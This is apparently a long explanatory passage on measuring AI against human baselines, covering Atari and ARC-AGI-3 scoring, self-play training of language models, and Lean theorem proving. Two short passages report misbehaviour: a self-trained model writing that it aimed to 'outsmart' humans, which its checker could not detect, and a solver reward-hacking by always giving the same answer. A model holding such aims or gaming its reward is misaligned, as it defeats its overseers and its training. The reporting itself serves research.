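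The tester's score is also a very uneven unit. Toromanoff and colleagues list the usual human baseline and the record for each game, with slightly different baselines from DeepMind's in some cases. Scoring the records on the usual scale gives these results:

| Game | Random play | Usual human baseline | World record | Record as a human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.34 | 14.6 | 21 | 118% |
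| Private Eye | 34.49 | 69,571.3 | 101,800 | 146% |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 2,974% |
| Video Pinball | 15,720.98 | 17,667.9 | 89,218,328 | about 4.6 million % |

A score of 100%, which matches the human tester, is close to the best anyone has done at Pong but barely better than pressing buttons at random in Video Pinball. Averaging these percentages across games lets one or two games dominate the result. Beating the tester also doesn't always take skill. In Centipede, a program that pushes the joystick up and right and fires in every frame scores 12,890, while the tester scored 11,963.

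The best agents of 2019 looked weak compared with the records. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median score of 3.1% and beat the record in four of 58 games. One reason was that the reward used in training differed from the score used to judge the agent, although people had chosen both. Like DQN, Rainbow-IQN received at most 1 point of reward at a time, however many points the game awarded. In Bowling, the game awards 300 points at once for ten strikes in a row, but the agent would have received only 1, so it learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one.

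### Beating the baseline on every game

Agent57, which Badia and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2020, was the first agent to beat the usual human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. The best earlier agents had beaten it on 51 and 52 games, and had often learned almost nothing in the rest. Badia and colleagues said the baseline represented "reasonable performance" and accepted that it might understate what people can do. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that agents were still far from superhuman and supplied human world records for all 57 games.

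Agent57 also needed far more practice than the tester. It took up to 78 billion frames to pass the baseline on the hardest games, which is about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A later agent, Bigger, Better, Faster, averaged above the human baseline after two hours of play, according to The Decoder. The tester had also practiced for two hours. This second comparison uses the human's amount of experience as a reference, which a final score does not include.

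### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released in March 2026, mainly measures that amount of experience, by counting the moves a player needs to work out and finish an unfamiliar game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 puzzle games, 25 of them public and the rest kept back for testing. Each appears as a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

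Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to format its reply. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players need only basic ideas, such as gravity and the difference between inside and outside. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games.

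An agent therefore has to discover a goal that the designers chose. They wrote a winning condition for every level, and the software detects when the player has met it.

The human baseline came from members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco, where 486 people took part in 90-minute sessions. Participants received a fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

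Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Games that too few people solved went back to their designers. The foundation's report that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how it selected them. It does not mean that a typical person can solve them all, since as many as eight of the ten testers may have failed to complete any given game.

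For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they took and selects the upper median, which is the third-best of four or five. An agent's score on the level is then

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is that person's number of actions and a is the agent's. If the person took 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive. The foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median on a level.

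Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this rule does not count computation, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move. The foundation acknowledges that using the number of actions to represent time, computing power, data and risk together is an "opinionated" choice. Its leaderboard shows the cost of each run separately.

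Scores are capped for each level and for each game. On a single level, using fewer moves than the human baseline earns extra credit only until the ratio of human moves to the system's moves reaches 1.15. The foundation's text gives the highest level score as 115%, but its formula squares the ratio, which allows 132%. The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so neither a game score nor the total can go above 100%.

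Suppose an agent finishes all five levels of a game. It matches the human baseline on the first four and takes twice as many actions on the last:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 = 75%

If the agent had beaten the baseline comfortably on the first four levels, the formula would have given it 96.5%, because the extra credit would have made up for most of the slow finish. An agent that needs half as many actions as people on every level gets 100%, the same score as an agent that exactly matches them.

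### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Assuming five levels a game, an agent that matched people on the tutorial level of every game and failed every later level would have scored 6.7%, so these models rarely finished even the tutorials efficiently. Seven months earlier, a much smaller system had scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a preview competition. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen.

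The result can depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. One harness, built at Duke University, let a model run code to search through its earlier moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* excludes such additions from the official leaderboard on the grounds that scores would otherwise partly measure the intelligence of whoever built the harness, which is the same complaint Brooks made about hidden human contributions.

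By November 2026 the scores were very different. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported them in two posts that month. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the foundation's verified results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Date | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | March 2026 | Official leaderboard | 0.1% |
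| GPT 5.4 | March 2026 | Official leaderboard | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | Official leaderboard | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Official leaderboard | 0.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points when only its set-up changed. A score of 100% reflects both the model and the software around it, so a buyer who runs the same model differently may get a lower score.

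The total scores below 100% are hard to interpret because they don't distinguish an agent that is nearly as good as people on every game from one that is unreliable. An agent that finished every level with about 13% more actions than the human baseline would score 79%. So would one that matched people on most games and could not finish the others.

### Learning over several attempts

ARC-AGI-3 tests a player's first encounter with a game, while *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tests how much a player improves by trying again. Its 20 text-based games have hidden rules, some of them deliberately odd. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not, so knowledge of real offices doesn't help and the player has to learn from what happens.

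Agents played most games five times and the five hardest games ten times. Their networks did not change between attempts, so they could learn only from notes or records of earlier play. In half of the games, the characters or layout changed with each attempt, but the rules stayed the same.

Li and colleagues measured the best score, the average score and two kinds of improvement. Learning gain is the average of the last few attempts minus the average of the first few. Learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores. If a player scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70, the gain is the average of 60 and 70 minus the average of 20 and 30, which is 40 points. The slope is 13 points per attempt.

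Between 21 and 30 college students played each game without AI tools or code. They were paid to take part, and the highest scores earned bonuses.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in the OpenCode harness | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
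| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best people still outscore the best agents, but the comparison favours people. The "top student" figure uses the best player in each game, so it may combine up to 20 different people, each picked from more than 20 players. An agent's figure is the average of its best scores in three separate trials. If those were 40, 60 and 80, the agent would get 60, whereas a top student with the same three scores would get 80. Of the 31 agent configurations, 30 outscored the average student. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were not tested because they came out the following month.

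The differences between games are more informative than the totals. The top students beat Claude Opus 5.5 in GemForge, where players combine ingredients to make gems, and in Grapevine, where they work out how something spreads through a network. Both games reward finding a new strategy. Opus 5.5 won in RedEye, which requires a long series of rescue steps in the right order. It also won in Model Auditor, where players predict the output of an unknown machine, but agents could write programs to work out the machine's rules and students could not. One of the two best students in Model Auditor ran 40 tests in the first attempt, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the last.

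Agents also repeated themselves more than the top students did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between one attempt and the next was 0.66 for agents using Claude Opus 5 and 0.54 for the top three students in each game. After a worse attempt, the students set a new personal best on the next one in 13 of 39 cases, and the agents did so in 52 of 238. With so few human cases, that difference could easily be chance. Repetition can hold an agent back, as it did in one GemForge run. After several failed attempts to make more valuable gems, Claude Opus 5 concluded that it could not be done and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

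Li and colleagues calculated that the best possible score in that game is 791. They use such figures instead of human scores to put the games on a common scale. They have an exact optimum for 14 games, a partly proved value for two and an estimate for four. The agent scored 426 points, or 54% of the maximum, so readers can tell that it stopped too early even if they don't know how the students played.

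### After a machine passes the human score

Human results serve several purposes in these tests, and not all of them end when a machine surpasses those results. One purpose is to show that a task is possible. The San Francisco testers showed that a newcomer can finish each ARC-AGI-3 game without instructions, and this remains true regardless of later results. An agent that finishes a game under the same conditions proves the same thing. Human testers were useful because in March 2026 they could finish the games and the leading models could not.

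The human score can also still serve as a unit after agents surpass it, as long as the scale has no cap. On such a scale, an agent can score 1,319%. ARC-AGI-3 caps scores at the human level, so they can't be used to compare agents that have reached that level. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it built the test to measure how far AI still falls short. A cap suits that purpose, but the foundation needs a harder test whenever a machine catches up.

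Scores measured against human players become harder to interpret when they rise far above the human level. Most people can imagine how someone plays a game after two hours of practice, so they can make sense of a score that is 50% or 100% of that person's. They have no comparable idea of playing 13 times as well. Even below 100%, the meaning of a score depends on which people set the mark, since an average student and a top student would set different ones.

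A natural next benchmark is the best score anyone has achieved. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts how many of 57 Atari games an agent plays at or above the human world record. If machines come to hold the records, agents can be compared with those scores in the same way, without using any person's performance. In either case, the criterion is the game's scoring rule, which humans chose. Because a record is only the best result so far, an agent's percentage of it can fall when another player or agent sets a new record.

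Another agent can serve as the reference instead of a human. Toromanoff and colleagues also scored Rainbow-IQN relative to its predecessor, Rainbow, whose score they set at 100%. This comparison is enough to measure progress, but agents trained in similar ways can share a weakness that none of them exposes, as happened with Go programs.

The theoretical optimum avoids both problems where someone can calculate it. Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the best possible score is 21–0. For tests of learning, though, the optimum is unclear. The ARC Prize Foundation estimates the fewest moves that a player who already knows the rules would need to finish each game. A newcomer needs extra moves to discover the rules, and how many depends on which rules seem likely beforehand. A player who happens to guess right needs almost none. The human baseline includes a reasonable allowance for this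 exploration, so it is harder to replace in these tests than in Breakout.

People's answers are even harder to replace when they are the standard for a correct answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level performance, which means scoring as well as people, from human-like behaviour, which includes making similar mistakes and being unsure about the same things. They asked 117 people to judge items from nine existing benchmarks on topics such as irony, social support and moral permissibility. On average, participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time, and on social support only 45%, which is below chance. A machine that scored 100% on those items would disagree with most people, and there is no equivalent of a game score to show that the machine was right.

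## Language models that write their own training problems

Go and Atari games have fixed rules and scoring, so an agent can practise on them for as long as its developers pay for the computing. Reasoning has no single set of rules. To train a language model to reason, developers usually collect thousands of problems with known answers, let the model attempt them, and reward it when its final answer is correct. The model works out its own steps, but people choose every question. Since 2025, several research groups have had the model write the questions too. They call this learning from "zero data", although most of them still test the model with exams that people wrote.

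### How Absolute Zero sets and marks its problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model in two roles. The model writes short Python programs as the proposer and answers questions about them as the solver. The Python interpreter runs the programs to determine the correct answers.

Every task involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1:

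- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input 5, and predicts the output, 11.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output 11, and looks for an input that produces it. If several inputs would work, any of them counts.
- **Induction.** The solver sees a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter then tests it on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

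The interpreter also filters the proposals. A program has to run without errors, use no packages from a list of those that could damage the computer, and give the same output when run twice. A program that prints a random number fails the last check, because the question would have no right answer.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

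r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and otherwise 1 − r̄

If the solver succeeds on 2 of 8 tries, r̄ is 0.25 and the proposer gets 0.75. If it succeeds on all 8 or on none, the proposer gets nothing, because the solver has little to learn from a task that is trivial or impossible. The highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver gets right only once in 8 tries, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty receive the highest reward. The reward for a task falls as the solver gets better at it, so the proposer has to keep finding harder ones.

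Before proposing each task, the model sees some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The researchers started the process with a program that returns its input, and they say the model could have started without it.

### Results on human-written tests

The final tests were three programming sets (HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench) and six mathematics sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench). Zhao and colleagues compared their model with models trained on human-selected problems. All of them started from some version of Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model.

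| Model | Human-selected training problems | Coding average | Mathematics average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before this training | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero, starting from that model | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 in coding | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

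Absolute Zero had the best overall average, but two of the models that had practised on human-written mathematics problems beat it in that subject. Its 0.3-point lead in coding is too small to mean much. The 15-point rise in mathematics is more impressive, since the model had practised only on Python. Some of that rise may come from learning to write out its steps, which would help on any exam.

Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at three billion parameters, 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The gains also depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points from Absolute Zero and 4.5 from an existing method that used human-selected problems.

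Training the proposer made little difference. When the researchers trained only the solver and gave the proposer just its instructions, the overall score of the ordinary Qwen model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. A pretrained model can already write usable programming exercises, presumably because it was trained on so many programs written by people.

The researchers also report several instances of worrying reasoning from the Llama version. In one, which they call the "uh-oh moment", the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One such sentence from a small model is weak evidence of a lasting aim, but the interpreter would not have detected such an aim, because it checks only whether the answer is right. The researchers concluded that the method reduces the need for people to select tasks but "still necessitates oversight".

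### Which human contributions could go

People still contributed in at least four ways. They wrote the text and code the base model first learned from, designed Python and its interpreter, chose the three task types, and wrote the tests used in the final evaluation.

Zhao and colleagues think two of these could be replaced. They suggest the feedback could come from the web, formal mathematics, a simulated world or the real world instead of Python. They also suggest a model could learn how to turn a proposal into a task with a checkable answer, which would make the fixed task types unnecessary. They propose no substitute for the pretrained model or the exams in their discussion.

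Absolute Zero's training never uses the exam questions, but without them the researchers could not have shown that practice on invented Python tasks improves performance in mathematics, or compared one version of the method with another. The training itself has to start from a pretrained model, at least in this design, because a network that starts from random numbers would not write Python that runs.

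### What other systems use instead

*R-Zero* does without the interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the official one, whether or not it is true. The Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. It is highest when half of them agree. If only 3 of 10 agree, the reward is 0.6. A penalty for questions with similar wording then reduces it. The Solver trains only on questions where between 3 and 7 of the ten answers agreed.

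The Challenger's instructions still use people as a reference for difficulty. They tell it to write competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, although nobody tests the problems on students. After three rounds, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had gained about 7 points on seven mathematics sets and about 5 on three exams of general knowledge and reasoning, which were also written by people.

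*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the reward but keeps the human examples. It addresses tasks such as booking a flight online, where a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. The agent starts from recordings of experts. At each step it also tries actions the expert did not take and observes the results, such as an error message after an invalid date. In one version of the method, the agent learns to predict these results. In another, it compares them with the result of the expert's action and learns from its own explanation of why the expert's choice was better.

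Across eight environments, both versions completed more tasks than an agent that only copied experts. They could match or beat it with at most half as many expert examples. Where a reliable reward existed, early experience also gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point. The final score in each environment measures success at tasks that people set.

In April 2026, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, called most current work on self-evolving agents "largely an illusion", because the improvement stops when people stop supplying rewards and instructions. Their own agent explores a website before it has any task and writes notes for later. It gets no reward while doing this, but it did during training:

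reward = success rate with the notes − success rate without them

If an agent correctly answers 12 of 30 questions about a website with its notes and 6 without them, the notes get a score of 0.2, the difference in accuracy. Calculating these scores required 600 questions with known answers, covering 20 websites. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, also provided examples of good exploration.

The researchers then tested the agent on two existing sets of questions. With its notes, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its success rate from 22.0% to 40.9% on WebWalker and from 41.1% to 57.4% on WebVoyager. Before training, the same model could also explore and take notes if told to, but its notes did not help, and it scored 19.5% and 40.8%. It had learned what was worth writing down from human-labelled questions and a teacher, so the term "reward-free" applies only to how people use the agent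 after training.

One of the strongest self-play results of the past year is in formal mathematics, where the proof checker Lean verifies the model's proofs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove. For each theorem it had not yet proved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related one for practice. A third copy, the Guide, rated the practice theorem for relevance and clarity. After 6.3 million generations, the model had proved more of the target theorems than a version almost 100 times larger could with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the small model used about 1,900 generations per target, including its work on practice theorems. The result also covers only the problems the model was training to solve, most of which began as human exercises.

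Other groups have extended the approach to information search and to tasks without a checkable answer. According to *Dr. Zero* (2026), search agents that train on their own questions can match or beat agents trained on human-selected questions. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that learns alongside the question-writer and the solver, but it relies on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer is set in advance.

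Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed even the pretrained model and started two networks from random weights. A generator writes programs in a tiny programming language, and a learner tries to predict each program's output byte by byte. The generator is rewarded for programs that push the learner further in the direction in which it has recently been improving. The researchers first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but decided against it because random noise is hard to predict and teaches the learner nothing.

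| System | What replaces the human task or reward | What training still takes from people or other models | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Its own Python tasks, marked by the interpreter | Pretrained model, Python, three task types | Human-written coding and mathematics sets |
| Huang and colleagues | Its own questions, marked by majority vote | Pretrained model, instructions for writing questions | Human-written mathematics and general exams |
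| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | The observed results of its actions | Pretrained model, expert demonstrations | Success at set tasks in eight environments |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Free exploration, with no reward during use | Pretrained model, 600 labelled questions, a teacher model | Set questions about websites |
| Bailey and colleagues | Its own practice theorems, marked by Lean | Pretrained model, 3,323 target theorems, instructions for the Guide | Number of those targets proved |
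| Cowsik and colleagues | Its own programs, chosen for learning progress | A programming language, the reward formula | Prediction of text, images, sound and DNA |

### Whether the improvement lasts

R-Zero's improvement did not last. The four-billion-parameter model's mathematics average reached 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. One likely cause is that the majority vote became less reliable as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the answers chosen by majority vote and found that 79% were right in the first round and 63% in the third.

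Wrong answers cannot fully explain the decline. In a separate check, the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its official answers were right, while the four-billion-parameter model was still at its peak when only 49% of its answers were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output loses variety and reinforces its own biases. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes such declines to questions that look different but repeat the same reasoning, and to questions that return in later rounds. R-Zero's penalty would miss both because it compares only the wording of questions within a single batch.

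*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) makes a theoretical case for a limit, arguing that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. This seems right for facts about the world, since a model can't learn who won yesterday's election by practising alone. But in one sense the rules of chess already contained everything that AlphaZero learned, and training turned them into skill. A model that practises with a Python interpreter can improve in the same way, because running a program shows whether the model was right about what it does. R-Zero has no comparable check, so if most of its answers contain the same mistake, that mistake is treated as correct.

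In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which part of the interpreter's work matters most. They trained a four-billion-parameter model in the style of Absolute Zero to predict what programs print. The rewards used the interpreter's answers in some runs and the model's own in others. In the latter, the solver received a higher reward when its 16 attempts agreed, and the proposer supplied the answers to its own tasks. The researchers also trained the model with and without the filter that rejects faulty programs. The model began at about 14% accuracy.

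| Basis of the rewards | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter's answers | 71% | 0.2% |
| The model's own answers | 67% | 0.7% |

The interpreter therefore mattered more for rejecting bad questions than for marking answers. Without the filter, the training set filled with programs whose output could change between runs, so even a reward based on true outputs became uninformative. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, which is an example of reward hacking (getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend).

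When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the faulty programs through the filter, the solver's agreement with itself began to exceed its accuracy on the training tasks, but its test score barely changed. When they let through 40%, its accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.4%. Its average score over several kinds of coding test was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the collapse.

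Even with a strict filter, the model stopped improving after 440 training steps. It learned quickly for about the first 160, then more slowly from old problems. By the end, fewer than 1% of the problems it proposed were usable, mainly because few were the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

Bailey and colleagues have the best evidence that an outside signal helps. When they removed both the target theorems and the Guide, the model invented plenty of difficult problems, but practising on them was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. With the targets but no Guide, more than 80% of the invented theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", and conclusions grew to almost ten times their normal length. These theorems received a high reward for being hard but solvable, but the model learned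 little from them. With both the targets and the Guide, the model kept proving new targets over about 200 rounds. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though it used twice as many generations.

The targets seem to have mattered more than the Guide. The researchers' fitted curve levels off at 67.1% of targets proved with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fit. The curve also suggests that even this method would leave about a third of the targets unproved in the long run. The Guide's standards were also partly human, since the researchers read many invented theorems, noted their flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions.

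Other experiments also suggest that adding outside material helps. *SPADE* (2026) reports that PasoDoble, a self-play system that bases its problems on pretraining text, keeps improving after R-Zero levels off. According to *SWE-growth* (2026), Anchored Self-Play keeps invented programming bugs realistic by showing the model reference examples. R-Zero also benefited from human data. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the average score across ten exams was 44.3 after training on R-Zero's questions, 45.0 after training on human-labelled ones and 45.7 after training on a mixture.

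Some self-play runs had not plateaued when training ended. On tests of predicting a program's inputs and outputs, Absolute Zero's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 training steps, although the 3-billion-parameter model appeared to have levelled off. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a model that plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. It did better when it kept inventing new bugs than when it trained only on repairing earlier ones. Both systems could run code to check their work, and the bug-repairing model practised on software that people had written.

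These experiments suggest that models training on problems they write themselves need something external to correct them, and that the training keeps working for longer when something also directs it towards useful problems. Python and Lean can both provide the correction, so a person doesn't have to do it during training. For direction, the successful systems have mostly relied on problems, text or software that people had already written. Most of the experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and in several of them larger models went longer before levelling off, so it is unclear when today's leading models would do so.

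### A fair test without human-written exams

It is hard to tell from human-written exams whether a model has gone beyond human data, because the base model may have been trained on the same or very similar questions from the web. The exams also cover only skills that people thought to test, so a model could become much better at something else without its score rising.

One alternative is to have a program generate the questions in a language the model has never seen. Pu and colleagues built something close to this, a small language with 15 operations on whole numbers. Its interpreter gives exactly one answer to every valid question, and nesting the operations more deeply makes a question harder. The base model got about 53% of the hardest test questions right. Training with the filter raised this to 60–63%, while training on the model's own answers without the filter lowered it to 18%.

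The model had practised in the same language it was tested in, so a stricter test would use a language created after training had finished and explain its rules in the question. The test would compare the self-trained model with a copy of the same base model trained on human-written problems with the same amount of computing power. Another copy would train on randomly generated problems, to show whether choosing problems well made any difference. People would still design the language, but they would not write the questions or the answers.

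Self-trained models could also set problems for each other, as Go programs play each other, with an interpreter checking the answers. One difficulty is abduction tasks, which give a program and its output and ask for an input that produces it. If the program thoroughly scrambles its input, it is easy to run but almost impossible to work backwards, so a model could beat every other model with tasks that it could not solve either. The rules would have to exclude such tasks, for example by counting a problem only if the model that set it can sometimes solve it from the question alone. The contest would rank the models against each other but, as in Go, could miss weaknesses they all share.

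Cowsik and colleagues used a third kind of test, the prediction of data that nobody produced as an exam. After training only on the output of invented programs, their learner had to predict the next byte of text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. The score, or loss, is the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions for each byte, so lower is better. It fell as the computing power spent on self-play, C, increased:

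L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain however much computing power the researchers used. A describes how large the rest of the loss is, and α describes how quickly it shrinks as computing power increases. For most kinds of data, the loss shrank at a rate comparable to that of models trained directly on such data. The learner also picked up skills such as reversing a string of symbols from a few examples. The generator discovered programs for the Fibonacci sequence and other familiar number patterns. The researchers found no Fibonacci program among 164 million randomly written ones.

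These models were tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used web text and DNA to choose some of the training settings. They also accept that self-play cannot teach facts about a particular world. But the test shows transfer from invented data to natural data without a question-writer, answer key or human score.

Evaluating self-play by prediction scores still requires someone to choose the data. Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with training on artificial sentences from human-designed grammars. Training on the grammars led to better predictions of text and computer code, while self-play led to better predictions of images, music and speech. Which method is better overall depends on how much weight each kind of data gets, and the weights can't be derived from the prediction scores.

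## Machine-checked mathematics

A Python interpreter can show that a program turns the input 5 into 11, but it cannot show that a statement holds for every whole number, because nobody can run a program on all of them. Mathematicians prove such statements instead, and a program called a proof checker can decide whether a proof is valid. Lean, which checked the proofs in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). When a system learns to prove theorems in Lean, every attempt can be checked without human involvement, and the result does not depend on whether a person could have found the proof.

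### What Lean checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. A person or a program writes a formal statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects each step.

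Take the natural numbers. They start at 0, and S(k) means the number after k, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Two rules define addition:

- Rule A: a + 0 = a
- Rule B: a + S(b) = S(a + b)

It seems obvious that 0 + n = n, but neither rule states it, since rule A has the 0 on the right. In Lean, the statement looks like this, with ℕ standing for the natural numbers:

`theorem zero_plus (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n`

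The proof uses induction. It shows that the statement holds for 0, and that if it holds for any number k, it also holds for the next one.

1. 0 + 0 = 0, by rule A.
2. Suppose that 0 + k = k.
3. Then 0 + S(k) = S(0 + k), by rule B.
4. S(0 + k) = S(k), by line 2.
5. So 0 + S(k) = S(k), and by induction 0 + n = n for every n.

If the author had given rule A as the reason for line 3, the kernel would have rejected the proof. The line is true, but rule A applies only when the number on the right is 0.

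Lean has many tools that find or fill in proof steps, and an AI system can serve as another. None of them has to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks everything they produce. The kernel can also have faults. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard mentions a recent "soundness bug", the kind of fault that could let a false proof through. For important results, people therefore also run independently written checkers.

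### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean. It treats proving a theorem much like playing a game. The position is whatever remains to prove. A move is a tactic, a command such as "use induction on n", and Lean returns the new position. The game ends when nothing remains to prove.

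Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof started from human examples. Its network learned from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's library of checked mathematics. It also needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so a system based on Google's Gemini model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, roughly 80 versions of each.

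Training then repeated the following steps:

1. AlphaProof received a statement and tried to prove or disprove it.
2. The network suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained. Each step cost one point, so a goal that seemed three steps from completion had a value of −3.
3. A search explored the most promising tactics. Some tactics, such as induction, split a goal into parts. The search then had to prove every part, so it judged the whole by the hardest one.
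4. Lean checked the result.
5. The network learned from each successful proof or disproof, which made harder statements easier to reach.

AlphaProof could train on Gemini's translations even when they were unfaithful. If Gemini left out a condition and turned a true theorem into a false statement, disproving that statement was still valid practice. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original.

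AlphaProof's best-known test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, which Google DeepMind (2024) reported as silver-medal level, one point short of gold. The comparison with students is loose, because contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems.

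DeepMind's staff translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation that was harmless in training would have mattered here, because a correct proof of the wrong statement earns no marks. The medal compares AlphaProof with human contestants, and the Olympiad problems were written for people, but Lean accepted AlphaProof's proofs under the same rules it applies to any proof.

### Proving the wrong theorem

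When Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid, but the formal statement may not express what its author meant, and the theorem may be unimportant.

Buzzard illustrates the problem of meaning with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A hasty translation into Lean might read:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

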